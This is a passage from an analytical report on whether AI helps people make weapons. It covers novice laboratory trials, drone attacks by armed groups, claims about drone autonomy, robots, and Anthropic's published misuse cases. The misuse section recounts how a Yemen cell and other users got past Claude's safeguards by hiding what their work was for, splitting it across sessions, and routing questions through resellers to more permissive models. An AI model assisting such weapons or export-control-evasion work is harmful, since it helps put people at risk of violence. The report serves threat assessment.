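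The conversation between the user and the model is another possible cause. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with an AI model and some without. On their own, the models identified the right conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. According to the University of Oxford (2026), participants often did not know what information the models needed, and the replies mixed good advice with bad. The scenarios required no manual skill. The models were older than those in the laboratory trial, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

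Something similar may have happened in the laboratory trial. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer-based biology tests, includes an experiment in which OpenAI's o4-mini, which the novices could also use, wrote a laboratory procedure that a robot carried out successfully. The two tasks were different, and the model in the robot experiment had software tools, but the result suggests that mid-2025 models could sometimes produce sound instructions that a novice might have failed to get from them.

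The newest models still give poor advice. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could often give such a hint, but a beginner usually could not.

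These decisions came from drug discovery and genomics research, where choosing the next experiment is probably harder than helping a novice follow an established procedure. The graders also compared each answer with what the laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice. The low scores are therefore better evidence that AI still struggles to direct research than that it would fail to help a novice with the 2025 tasks.

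### Easier and harder than working in secret

The trial's conditions also affected how much advice and skill mattered. Some made the work easier than it would be for a covert actor. The organisers provided a stocked laboratory, tested samples from the second core task and returned the results within 24 hours. Participants quickly found out whether an attempt had worked, which is essential for learning by trial and error. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks, especially the second core task, and relaxed the standard for moving on from the warm-up when few people met it at first.

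Other conditions, such as the four-hour sessions and the ban on asking anyone for technical help, made the work harder. A real plotter could work through the night or ask an expert a harmless-looking question, though that would carry some risk of exposure.

Motivation is harder to judge. Participants received an hourly wage and a completion bonus, and they attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, so they were not indifferent. But 13 people in the AI group left early or missed too many sessions, and they may account for many of the 17 who never requested materials for the second core task. Someone set on causing harm might persist much longer, as Breivik did. Active Site attributes the low success rates in both groups partly to the compressed timetable and partly to the difficulty of the tasks and the participants' inexperience.

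The easier conditions mostly helped with the hands-on stage, so the trial probably understates how much that stage would hold back someone in an improvised laboratory. The ban on outside help mostly affected planning, so the trial may overstate how often a novice would be stuck with a bad plan. More time would help with both planning and hands-on work. No one has measured whether these differences cancel out, so it is risky to treat the trial's success rates as estimates for the real world.

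### What the next trial could separate

In his commentary for METR, Righetti says one lesson from running the trial is that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI can do outside them. A trial measures the model and its users together, so a low score could mean that the model gave bad advice or that people had not learned to use it well. Other companies may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful, and a trial held soon after the model's release would not capture the tools' effect.

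Righetti proposes regular trials that are separate from any release. He says this works only if a company can act on a worrying result that arrives after a model's release. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but it cannot take back one that people have already downloaded.

Righetti also found that skilled staff, especially people who can run a complicated operation, are harder to find than money. For example, someone has to read hundreds of pages of conversations to find where the models gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues have since done some of this work and found that the original coding confused planning failures with hands-on failures for far too many people.

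He also expects that many important threat models will need trials that are much harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult to define. He therefore wants researchers to start pilot studies now. Finally, he argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good safeguards take time to build. The reanalysis strengthens this argument, because if newer models can remove a major cause of failure within about a year, a reassuring result may be out of date before a company can build safeguards from scratch.

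A better design could directly separate the effects of advice and skill. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same AI training software. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

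That task involved no laboratory work, but a laboratory trial could use the same design. If novices with a newer model did better than novices with an older one, the improvement would have to come from the model, because random assignment would have spread manual skill evenly between the groups. Another group could receive a plan that experts had checked. Its failures would be a much cleaner measure of hands-on difficulty than the results of the 29 people in the reanalysis, who had partly selected themselves.

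Righetti says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the organisers have recruited participants, because most of the costs are fixed. Recruiting enough people would be harder. The 2025 trial had 153 people in only two groups, and it would probably not have detected a doubling of the odds of finishing. Adding groups would require even more people, although a trial of a single task with a higher success rate could use fewer.

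## What improvised armed drones show about engineering barriers

People can get past a hard engineering step through better advice or more practice, or by buying a product from a manufacturer that has already solved it. Small drones are an example of such a product. Building an aircraft that holds steady in the wind, obeys its controls and sends back clear pictures used to take a team of engineers, but now almost anybody can buy one. Armed groups that could never have designed such an aircraft have been killing people with them since 2016, years before the current chatbots existed. Drones are therefore a good case for studying how much harm follows when a product removes most of the engineering difficulty, and what obstacles remain.

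### Islamic State over Mosul

*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) dates the jihadist group's first drone killing to October 2016, when two Kurdish soldiers died while examining one of its drones. By spring 2017, about half a year later, the group was making between 60 and more than 100 drone attacks a month in Iraq and Syria during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul. Preparation took longer than that, since forms that Iraqi forces found in Mosul show that fighters were already recording drone missions in 2015. Rassler thinks the planning began at least a year before the campaign took off.

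General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, recalled a day in early 2017 when 70 of the group's drones flew and the Iraqi advance "nearly came to a screeching halt". But military officials believed the drones had killed only somewhat more than a dozen people. If the group kept up even 60 attacks a month from March to June, it made at least 240, so there was probably less than one death for every ten attacks.

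The number of wounded is much less certain. Rassler puts it in the dozens, but he also quotes a Mosul surgeon who estimated in February 2017 that his hospital was receiving at least ten drone casualties a day. At that rate, the hospital would have received at least 140 in two weeks. Either the surgeon was describing an unusually bad period or Rassler's overall figure is far too low.

Buying the aircraft solved only part of the group's problem. It also needed a steady supply, and Rassler traces its purchases to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Investigators who traced nine captured drones found other sellers, so the group probably had several supply networks. It had factories, tools and explosives because it had seized cities and military bases. A central office set manufacturing standards for its weapons, and drone crews filled in checklists before and after flights.

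Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that most covert weapons programmes lacked an organisation like this. Islamic State could build one because it governed territory and did not have to hide its workshops from the local police. Using consumer drones meant the group did not have to design an aircraft, but it still needed much integration and management work to turn scattered purchases into 60 attacks a month.

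The campaign had faded by September 2017, when observers reported only seven Islamic State drones. The group was losing territory and power generally, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to better defences and how much to the loss of workshops and storage sites.

### Six slow years in Colombia, then a surge

In February 2017, when the attacks were near their height, Stratfor's *Beyond the Buzz* predicted that the technique would be hard to copy outside Islamic State's core territory. A year later, Rassler expected it to spread to other groups and wars. It eventually did, but in Colombia this took so long that Stratfor's forecast seemed correct for years.

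Colombian armed groups made their first recorded drone attacks in 2018, according to ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026). Five years later such attacks were still almost unheard of. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives two counts of what happened next, one from the conflict monitor ACLED and the other from the defence ministry:

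| Year | ACLED | Defence ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 38 | 61 |
| 2025 | 149 | 333 |

The attacks also spread from 12 municipalities in 2024 to 41 in 2025. By then, almost all the major armed groups were believed to be using armed drones. The Ideas for Peace Foundation, a Colombian think tank, counted 323 attacks from January to September 2026, 95% more than in the same months of 2025.

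The exact numbers are uncertain, though every series rises steeply. Arab News' *Drone attack kills 3 Colombian soldiers* reports that the same ministry documented 115 attacks on troops in 2024, nearly twice the 61 in the table, which would make the rise to 333 about 190%. The UN Mine Action Service, UNMAS (2026), cites an increase of 445%, but this appears to be calculated from the ministry's 61 and 333, so it does not independently confirm them.

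Consumer drones were on sale throughout the quiet years, so a lack of suitable aircraft cannot explain the delay. Perhaps the drones had to become cheaper or better first, or the groups had little reason to change methods that worked, or they needed to see somebody else succeed, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says scientists do. The published counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but all of them imply that a threat model should not assume misuse will follow as soon as a product makes it feasible, or treat several quiet years as proof that the barrier is holding.

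Drone attacks in West Africa hint that some of the know-how still depends on experienced people. In a comment for ACLED, Serwat notes that Islamic State's West African branch had been involved in only 16 recorded drone incidents since 2024, ten of them attacks, although it belongs to the network that pioneered the method. When a neighbouring branch claimed an attack on the airport at Niamey, in Niger, the attackers in its video spoke a language more common in the West African branch's area. Serwat thinks experienced drone operators may have come to help. If so, the neighbouring branch needed visitors as well as equipment, much as the Soviet production plant had needed visits from the weapon's designers. The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on the language spoken in one video.

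ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state armed groups worldwide, including insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, that used drones in an attack at least once in the previous five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. In 2010, only three countries had armed drones, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army. Those drones were purpose-built military aircraft. Most of the groups in ACLED's count have nothing comparable, but much simpler drones were good enough for what they wanted to do.

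### How much harm an attack does

Mexico has the most complete public count. In April 2021 the defence secretary acknowledged that criminal groups had used armed drones in at least three states, and cited an attack that wounded two police officers, according to KEDT (2026), an American public broadcaster. The army first acknowledged in August 2024 that such drones had killed soldiers.

*Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) identified 221 attacks from publicly available information, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). Of these, 27 were fatal, killing 77 people in total. About 88% of the recorded attacks killed nobody, and the true share is probably higher, because an attack on a remote village that hurts no one may never reach the news.

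Colombia's figures are of the same order. B.T.'s *Guerillaer i Colombia mere end fordobler droneangreb i 2026* (2026) reports that the country's ombudswoman counted 121 attacks from January to May 2026, which killed 21 people and wounded 145. About a third of the people hit were civilians. There was about one death for every six attacks, compared with one for every three in Mexico. That difference could easily come from how attacks are counted, so it doesn't show that Mexican cartels are twice as good at drone attacks.

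Even the number of people killed by drones is disputed. Slides that the broadcaster Caracol TV put online attribute 18 of the 360 Colombian soldiers and police killed between 2022 and 2026 to drones, or 5%. Gustavo Petro, who was president until August 2026, put the number of soldiers and police killed by drones at 58. Drones are not yet the main weapon in that war, but the threefold difference between these figures makes it hard to tell how fast they are becoming important.

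Counting deaths also misses some of the harm. Residents of Mosul told reporters they checked the sky before leaving home, and the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence says armed drones in Mexico can force people to move away. A threat model that counts only deaths would give such attacks almost no weight.

The same office reports that in early 2025 several Mexican cartels were making hundreds of drone flights a day, mostly to watch border authorities. Recorded attacks averaged less than one a week, so a shortage of aircraft or pilots was probably not what kept them rare. Arming a drone may be much harder than flying one, or the cartels may find surveillance and smuggling more useful. Choice seems to play a part, since one cartel made 20 recorded attacks in 2024, 15 of them within 72 hours in March, but only two in 2025.

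### Most drones miss, and drones cause most of the casualties

The war in Ukraine shows how much drone production can grow when a state adds money and factories. According to Molloy, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year. The armed forces started without a formal specialism for drone operators and now have a separate branch for uncrewed systems. Most of the drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video. Molloy attributes about 80% of battlefield casualties to drones. In the Reuters report *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian tank commander says that armoured vehicles no longer go into open fields.

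Yet most of these drones fail. Robert Brovdi, the commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment, put the success rate at 20% to 40% on both sides in an interview for Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*. Jajcay (2025) describes his six months as a volunteer on a drone team in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. He estimated a success rate of 20% to 30%, according to Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower*, which lists failing parts, jamming, bad weather and darkness among the causes of failure. Soldiers also shoot some drones down.

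The two estimates agree fairly well, but both come from individuals describing the units they knew. Brovdi counted an attack as a success only if the drone reached and struck its target and somebody recorded the impact. This omits unrecorded hits, which makes the rate too low, but includes hits that did little damage, which makes it too high as a measure of harm. His figure for Russian drones is presumably a guess based on the attacks his own side faced.

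An army can tolerate a failure rate of 60% to 80%, which would end most engineering projects, because it makes so many attempts. Molloy puts Ukraine's average use in 2025 at more than 200,000 drones a month. If all of them flew attacks and only a fifth succeeded, there would still be 40,000 hits a month. Repetition works because attempts are cheap, feedback is quick and no police interfere. Someone with one drone has at best the same odds per flight, and probably worse, because Brovdi and Jajcay were describing trained crews supported by workshops.

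Long-range attacks have lower success rates. Euromaidan Press (2025) quotes an analysis by RUSI, a British defence institute, of Ukrainian attacks on well-protected targets in Russia. Out of 100 to 150 drones costing $20,000 to $80,000 each, about ten get through, and the small charge they carry often does "negligible damage that can quickly be repaired". A single salvo would cost between $2 million and $12 million. Flying that far takes so much fuel that the aircraft can carry little else. Skill and advice cannot remove this trade-off, though a richer actor can pay for a bigger aircraft.

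Defences are an unusual barrier because an opponent keeps changing them. In Mosul, troops attacked by drones could at first respond only with small arms. In Myanmar, cheap drones gave resistance groups an edge over the army's fortified bases, but the army has belatedly begun to gain ground, as Richard Horsey of the International Crisis Group told War on the Rocks. Colombia's government announced a national anti-drone shield in 2026 at an estimated cost of $1.8 billion, but the next government dropped it as unworkable. Experts quoted by ABC News blame slow procurement, which doesn't constrain the armed groups. A success rate measured in Ukraine, where both armies jam constantly, may therefore understate how effective the same drone could be against a police station in Cauca, Colombia.

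Controls on supply seem to have helped Colombia less than its officials hoped. The ministries proposed a law in July 2025 to regulate the import, sale and registration of drones. In November 2026, police raided what they called a "drone and explosives manufacturing center" in the city of Pasto. Camilo Mendoza, a retired air force major, said that armed groups had learned to produce their own drones as legal imports became harder. The raid suggests that restricting a finished product works best against people who cannot make a substitute, and that the number of such people shrinks over time, though one raid does not show how much of the supply now comes from such places.

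### What a shop-bought drone leaves out

Every organisation described so far already had explosives, fighters and somewhere to work before it took up drones. Islamic State had captured arsenals, and the Colombian groups had been at war for decades. Drones gave them a better way to deliver weapons they already had. In terms of Sandberg and Nelson's model, drones removed a step, which should shift some of the danger towards weaker actors. That shift has happened, and hundreds of armed groups now have a capability that once belonged to a few air forces.

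It is much harder to tell whether the ability to build armed drones has spread to individuals. A person acting alone can buy the same aircraft and learn to fly it in an afternoon. They still lack the explosives, which Breivik made only with difficulty. They also have no one to learn from, cannot test openly, and may not get a second attempt if the first fails in public, whereas a group that loses a drone can launch another.

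The data on lone plotters doesn't show how much consumer drones help them. Police and security services stopped most of the European lone-actor plots described earlier, but those plots date from before armed consumer drones were in routine use. ACLED's count covers groups, so it leaves out individuals. The safest reading is that a consumer drone multiplies the chance of success for someone who can already do everything else, and that few people acting alone can. The remaining stages, and the risk of arrest at each, provide more protection than the difficulty of obtaining an aircraft ever did.

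### Autonomy announced and autonomy fielded

AI could lower the barrier again by taking over from the pilot. Both armies in Ukraine badly want this, but claims of success have been premature more than once. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* describes an early case in which Russia and Ukraine both boasted of drones that tracked targets with AI. Expert analysis then suggested that neither had made the technology work well enough for war.

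Assessments in 2025 were similar. In March, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that true autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". It used the US military's definition, under which a system must pursue goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. In June, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described a race to develop AI drones, which neither side was yet fielding at scale. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported that finding alongside Ukraine's announcement of a successful attack with such drones. Both can be true, because a well-prepared operation against chosen targets is a much easier test than daily use by thousands of ordinary crews.

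The gap has since narrowed. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of an AI-equipped version of Russia's Shahed long-range drone to June 2025. That October, Ukrainian forces intercepted a different Russian model that, by Frontliner's account, identifies and selects targets by itself, and in 2026 Russia unveiled another. Despite its title, Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes one source as saying that "we are already deep into practical battlefield autonomy".

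Much of this disagreement is about what counts as autonomy. Software that helps with one part of a flight is already common, and Frontliner calls its use in Russian drones widespread. In early 2025, CSIS could not find a machine that finds its own way through an unpredictable battle and decides what to attack. An intercepted example or an unveiling does not show that such machines now work reliably or in large numbers. Molloy, whose interviews run to mid-2026, calls the past two years the start of an "industrialised autonomy era", but the FPV drones that she describes as the infantry of Ukraine's drone force still have human pilots.

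Cheap aircraft, mass production and trained crews made drones the cause of most casualties in a major war before the drones were autonomous in any strict sense. Autonomy would matter more to an actor with few trained people than to an army that has spent years training them, which is a reason to watch how quickly the software moves from military programmes into products that anyone can buy. Autonomy would not repair a faulty part or let a small drone carry more.

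AI that helps choose targets needs no new weapon. Molloy reports that drones already provide 86% of the targeting information available to Ukrainian commanders, far more video than people can comfortably watch. For an army whose weapons and crews are ready, sorting through that material can be the slowest stage, so software that speeds it up takes effect at once. The physical barriers in this report offer no protection in this case, because the army overcame them years ago. Protection depends instead on whether the information is right and whether anyone checks it before firing.

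## Recorded attempts to use AI in weapons work

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It provides some evidence of what people working on weapons ask of AI, which laboratory trials cannot show because their volunteers mean no harm. Six of its cases concern conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Five more concern biology, and Anthropic believes that no company had previously published such evidence about its own products. None of the 11 cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models.

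### The Yemen cell

A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic compares this to delegating work on a small engineering team.

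Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the requests, partly because the users hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions. The cell eventually test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since within hours the users asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, but says it has only a limited view of the overall programme.

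The company banned the accounts it linked to the cell and shared what it knew with governments and other companies. By then, the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so the group can presumably keep testing designs on a computer despite the bans. Unlike a team's shared know-how, the toolkit would also remain usable if the group split up, as long as someone still knew how to use it.

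Anthropic did not name the group, but according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the context makes clear that it was the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls northern Yemen. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, is quoted in El Deeb's (2026) Associated Press report, *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*. He called it "unreasonable and illogical" that the Houthis would rely on open sources to develop weapons, and said their forces already had modern and varied production capabilities.

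An official would probably deny the story whether or not it was true, and a movement with its own weapons factories could still want help with software. But al-Assad's description of those capabilities fits Anthropic's finding that the users in all four weapons development cases already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. The Yemen case is therefore poor evidence about what AI could do for a group without either.

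### Two readings of a failed test

GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), an analysis from a research network on extremism and technology, gives the more alarming interpretation of the case. It describes this as the first publicly documented case at this scale in which a non-state group replaced an engineering team with a commercial AI tool to improve ballistic missiles. If that is right, AI mainly lowered the organisational barrier by reducing the number of specialists the cell had to recruit.

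But the title overstates the evidence. AI filled a gap in a team that already knew its hardware, and nothing published shows that any missile became more accurate or flew further as a result.

The more reassuring reading is that engineering difficulties caused the rocket to fail even though the cell had hardware, some expertise and a capable programming assistant. But competent programmes also have failed tests, so a single failure is weak evidence of how long the barrier will hold. Anthropic has not published the cause. A better model might avoid the mistake if Claude's code was at fault, but better code alone might not have helped if the hardware was at fault or did not work with the software. The laboratory trials similarly left it unclear whether novices failed because they got bad advice or because they lacked hands-on skill.

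The users' quick return shows that they were using AI in their cycle of testing and repair. Trial and error is more useful with rockets than with cell cultures because a rocket malfunction is much easier to notice than a subtle mistake in a culture. It is unclear from the published account whether Claude gave a diagnosis and whether it was right. The return is good evidence that the cell found Claude worth consulting, but not that Claude helped to fix the rocket.

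Even a perfect assistant could speed up only part of the cycle. Suppose a group needs four weeks to diagnose a failure and eight weeks to build and prepare the next rocket. If AI cut the diagnosis to one week, the cycle would shrink from 12 weeks to nine, because building and preparing the rocket would still take eight. The group could run only a third more tests in the same time, even though it diagnosed failures four times as fast.

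A more accurate diagnosis might matter more than a faster one. If each test has a 20% chance of success, four tests give a 59% chance of at least one success. If better diagnoses raised the chance per test to 40%, that figure would rise to 87%. A group that can run several tests could therefore gain a lot from an assistant that diagnoses failures more accurately than its own engineers, even if each new rocket takes just as long to build.

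The case may also be less reassuring than it looks because of how Anthropic learned about the test. El Deeb explains that the company knows the rocket failed because the users asked why. If the rocket had worked, they would have had less reason to come back, and Anthropic might never have heard about it. Such records are therefore likely to contain more failures than successes.

### Other help with weapons

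The other weapons cases involved people with better access to specialists or factories. A small Russian team, probably freelancers, used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose and strike targets without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report any flights. Anthropic could not verify the team's claim that it had state funding.

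GNET sees this as a second example of a non-state group using AI to make up for a shortage of specialists, and as a possible sign of a larger pattern. That is possible, but two cases that Anthropic chose because they were notable cannot establish a trend. The Russian team also seems to have had plenty of its own expertise, since Anthropic describes the team as specialised and links it to a regional university with a federal research centre.

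Two Chinese users had apparent links to the defence industry or military research. One produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for a naval defence system, and the other built 12 versions of a program for planning attacks on air defences. Neither result is a weapon, but a user with access to a state's factories and test ranges may need only the design or the paperwork. Saving time on that work could therefore bring such a user closer to a working system than it would bring the Yemen cell.

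In the second Russian case, a procurement manager used Claude to get around restrictions on access. Claude helped find intermediaries, draft enquiries that disguised who would use the goods, and write briefings that openly described evading European export controls. Some of the correspondence concerned an order that the user said had already shipped. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to detect because each request looks mundane.

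### Five cases in biology

The users in the biology cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries. The cases differ in how much Claude did and in what the company could learn about physical work:

| Users | Help from Claude | Signs of physical progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers using an unauthorised platform, with one project at a military institute | Editing, after filters had blocked the first requests | Work had probably gone beyond a funding proposal |
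| A researcher in a region where Anthropic offers no service | Planning, data analysis and editing, from weaker models | Early plan, with probable access to samples |
| A reseller's customer, writing for a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application in about an hour | None reported |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Computer work on compounds with medical and harmful uses | None reported |
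| A researcher in a national programme | Similar computer work, and progress reports | None reported |

Most entries in the last column are inferences. In the first case, Anthropic saw research documents that went beyond a proposal and concluded that the work itself had probably advanced. In the second, it says all its evidence pointed to a plan in a very early phase, yet it also cites the case as evidence of active laboratory programmes. Both could be true if an established laboratory was planning a new project, but Anthropic could see only what the researcher typed or uploaded.

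Intent was even harder to judge. All five projects had possible peaceful uses, and the fourth had an explicit medical goal. The fifth looks more suspicious because the researcher told Claude to keep progress reports vague about what the project was studying. All the users, or the resellers who served them, also evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions or otherwise hid what they were doing.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that "it is not possible to determine what, if any, relationship" the research had to a state weapons programme. Evading access controls can be a sign of secrecy, but an ordinary scientist in a blocked country would also have to do it to use the best tools. To judge a project, he would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that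 the country has a weapons programme. A link to a military institute proves little by itself, since the US military also funds infectious disease research.

Anthropic banned accounts, but its filters let the third application through and largely allowed the work in the last two cases. The New York Times headline about Anthropic blocking possible efforts to build biological weapons therefore overstates what the cases show. The company says it designed the filters to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, and that they cannot reliably identify a specialist's intent. It describes the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls, and "not of the imminence of biological threats".

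None of these cases shows a novice overcoming the difficulties of laboratory work. The users already had scientific training, and several had the support of institutions and probably access to laboratories, so the cases are evidence about how much AI helps experts. Even for them, the help was uneven. Anthropic thinks the second researcher got mainly clerical assistance, because its filters had confined the work to its weakest models. Writing a whole grant application in an hour saves a lot of time, but the laboratory still has to win the money and do the experiments.

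The first case also shows that a ban may achieve little. The platform's operator regained access within days of losing it, and later set up the service to send sensitive questions to more permissive models. Anthropic's filters limited what Claude contributed, but the researchers may have found the same help elsewhere.

### What a company can see

Anthropic's records cover only the Claude users it caught. They leave out anyone who used only a model run on their own computer (the Chinese user with the air-defence program ran one alongside Claude) and most of what people asked other companies' models. Some services that give access to Claude also keep no record of conversations. Anthropic published only the most notable and novel cases it found, and says they are not typical of misuse.

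These gaps make it impossible to count attempts. If the six weapons cases were all that Anthropic had caught, the total would be 12 users at a detection rate of one in two, or 120 at one in 20. Nobody outside the company knows how many cases it left out, and even Anthropic cannot know how many it missed. A threat model therefore cannot take the number of attempts or their success rate from these cases.

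The people a company catches may also differ from those it misses. Anthropic points out that openly stating a harmful aim suggests a lack of sophistication, while more skilled users can make their requests look legitimate. Long projects also leave more traces, and the Yemen cell's work spanned many sessions. Someone who asked a few harmless-looking questions and then spent months failing to build a weapon at home might never attract attention. The absence of lone novices from these 11 cases is therefore weak evidence that none had tried.

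Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Without a similar search of institutions in friendly countries, nobody can say whether the worrying minority was unusually large.

The cases also lack a comparison group, so they cannot show how much uplift Claude gave. Without Claude, the Yemen cell might have hired a programmer, adapted existing software more slowly or given up. Each possibility implies a different amount of uplift, and the published evidence does not indicate which is most likely.

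Outsiders cannot check most of this. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions. Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the cases, since it uses the biology ones to argue for checking users' identities and retaining their data. But it admitted that its safeguards had missed weapons work and that banned users had returned, which a company trying only to look good would probably have left out.

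Governments and United Nations panels have usually uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. Hardware shows what a group managed to build, but usually only once it is built. Conversations with an AI model can reveal a project much earlier, while its members are still asking for help, but they seldom show what happened in the workshop. If investigators recovered one of the Yemen cell's rockets, they could compare its software with the code Claude helped write, and perhaps find out whether that code was part of the problem.

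## Whether robots and automated laboratories can replace skilled hands

In the laboratory trials and the recorded weapons cases, AI gave advice or wrote software, and people did the physical work. A machine that could do that work on instruction might spare a novice months of practice. General-purpose robots may eventually do this work, and automated laboratories already run some experiments with little human handling. The two could affect misuse differently, because a laboratory can turn a customer away, while a robot maker has less control over how a buyer uses the robot.

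### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025, Anthropic tested how much Claude helps people program an unfamiliar robot (*Project Fetch*, 2025). Eight employees, none of them robotics experts, had a day to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly assigned four to a team with Claude and four to a team without it. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself.

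Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude discarded the easiest method because some of the information online was wrong. That team had not connected by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instructions and approved the model's commands. They left out the tasks that required a person to use a hand controller.

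| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 min 35 s |
| All five tasks in the comparison | Did not finish | 264 minutes | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetched the ball by itself | No | No | No |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the quicker team on the four shared tasks. Ten months earlier, Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie and colleagues say the improvement came from general progress in the models, not from an effort to make them better at robotics.

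Opus 4.7 could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. The volunteers had done this after some practice by steering the robot with a controller. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was physically capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very likely do the same with more time and supporting software.

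Two teams of four are a tiny sample, and the volunteers used Claude every day, so losing it may have slowed one team more than it would slow most people. The gap between three hours and ten minutes is too large for this to matter much. A more important limitation is that the robot could already walk. Its manufacturer, like the makers of consumer drones, had solved a hard control problem, so nobody in either experiment had to design a robot or teach one to walk.

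### Why programming improved before physical control

Connecting to a robot depends mostly on explicit knowledge, much of it online. The connection either works or fails, and trying again takes seconds, so the task suits trial and error. Language models are also trained on a great deal of code.

Controlling a rolling ball leaves less room for error. The controller has to detect where the ball went, identify how the last command caused the error, and correct it before the ball has gone much further. Each mistake also means that the next attempt starts from a different position. People learn this sort of control by practice.

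Speed is another difficulty. *Labference* (2026), a test of robots on laboratory tasks, reports about 30 minutes of computing per trial for roughly 50 seconds of movement. That delay does no harm when the objects sit still on a bench, but it is too long for handling a moving object such as a ball. Clumsiness also did not explain every failure in the test, since in some trials the robot successfully moved a weight, but it was the wrong one.

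A model can partly make up for its slowness by learning a task slowly and then writing a fast program to do it. Anthropic watched Claude adjust a laser, check the result through a camera and try again until it understood how the beam moved. Claude then wrote a script that aligned the laser without further reasoning. At QuEra, a quantum computing company, an AI agent developed a controller that, without human help, returned a laser to the exact frequency required 99.3% of the time. These models can therefore do precise work when an instrument gives accurate readings of its own state and the same situation recurs. Much of the bench work that novices found hard in the 2025 trial meets these conditions less well.

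Robots also have far less training data than chatbots, because the internet is full of text but has few records of how hands move and what they feel. Companies are now collecting such data, and it seems to help a lot.

### Humanoids in factories and homes

Figure, a Californian robotics company, deployed its Figure 02 humanoid for 11 months at a BMW plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours of running time. It had to place three parts in each cycle, to within five millimetres. Figure's targets were to place all parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift. Assembly Magazine points out that Figure did not publish how well the robots met these targets.

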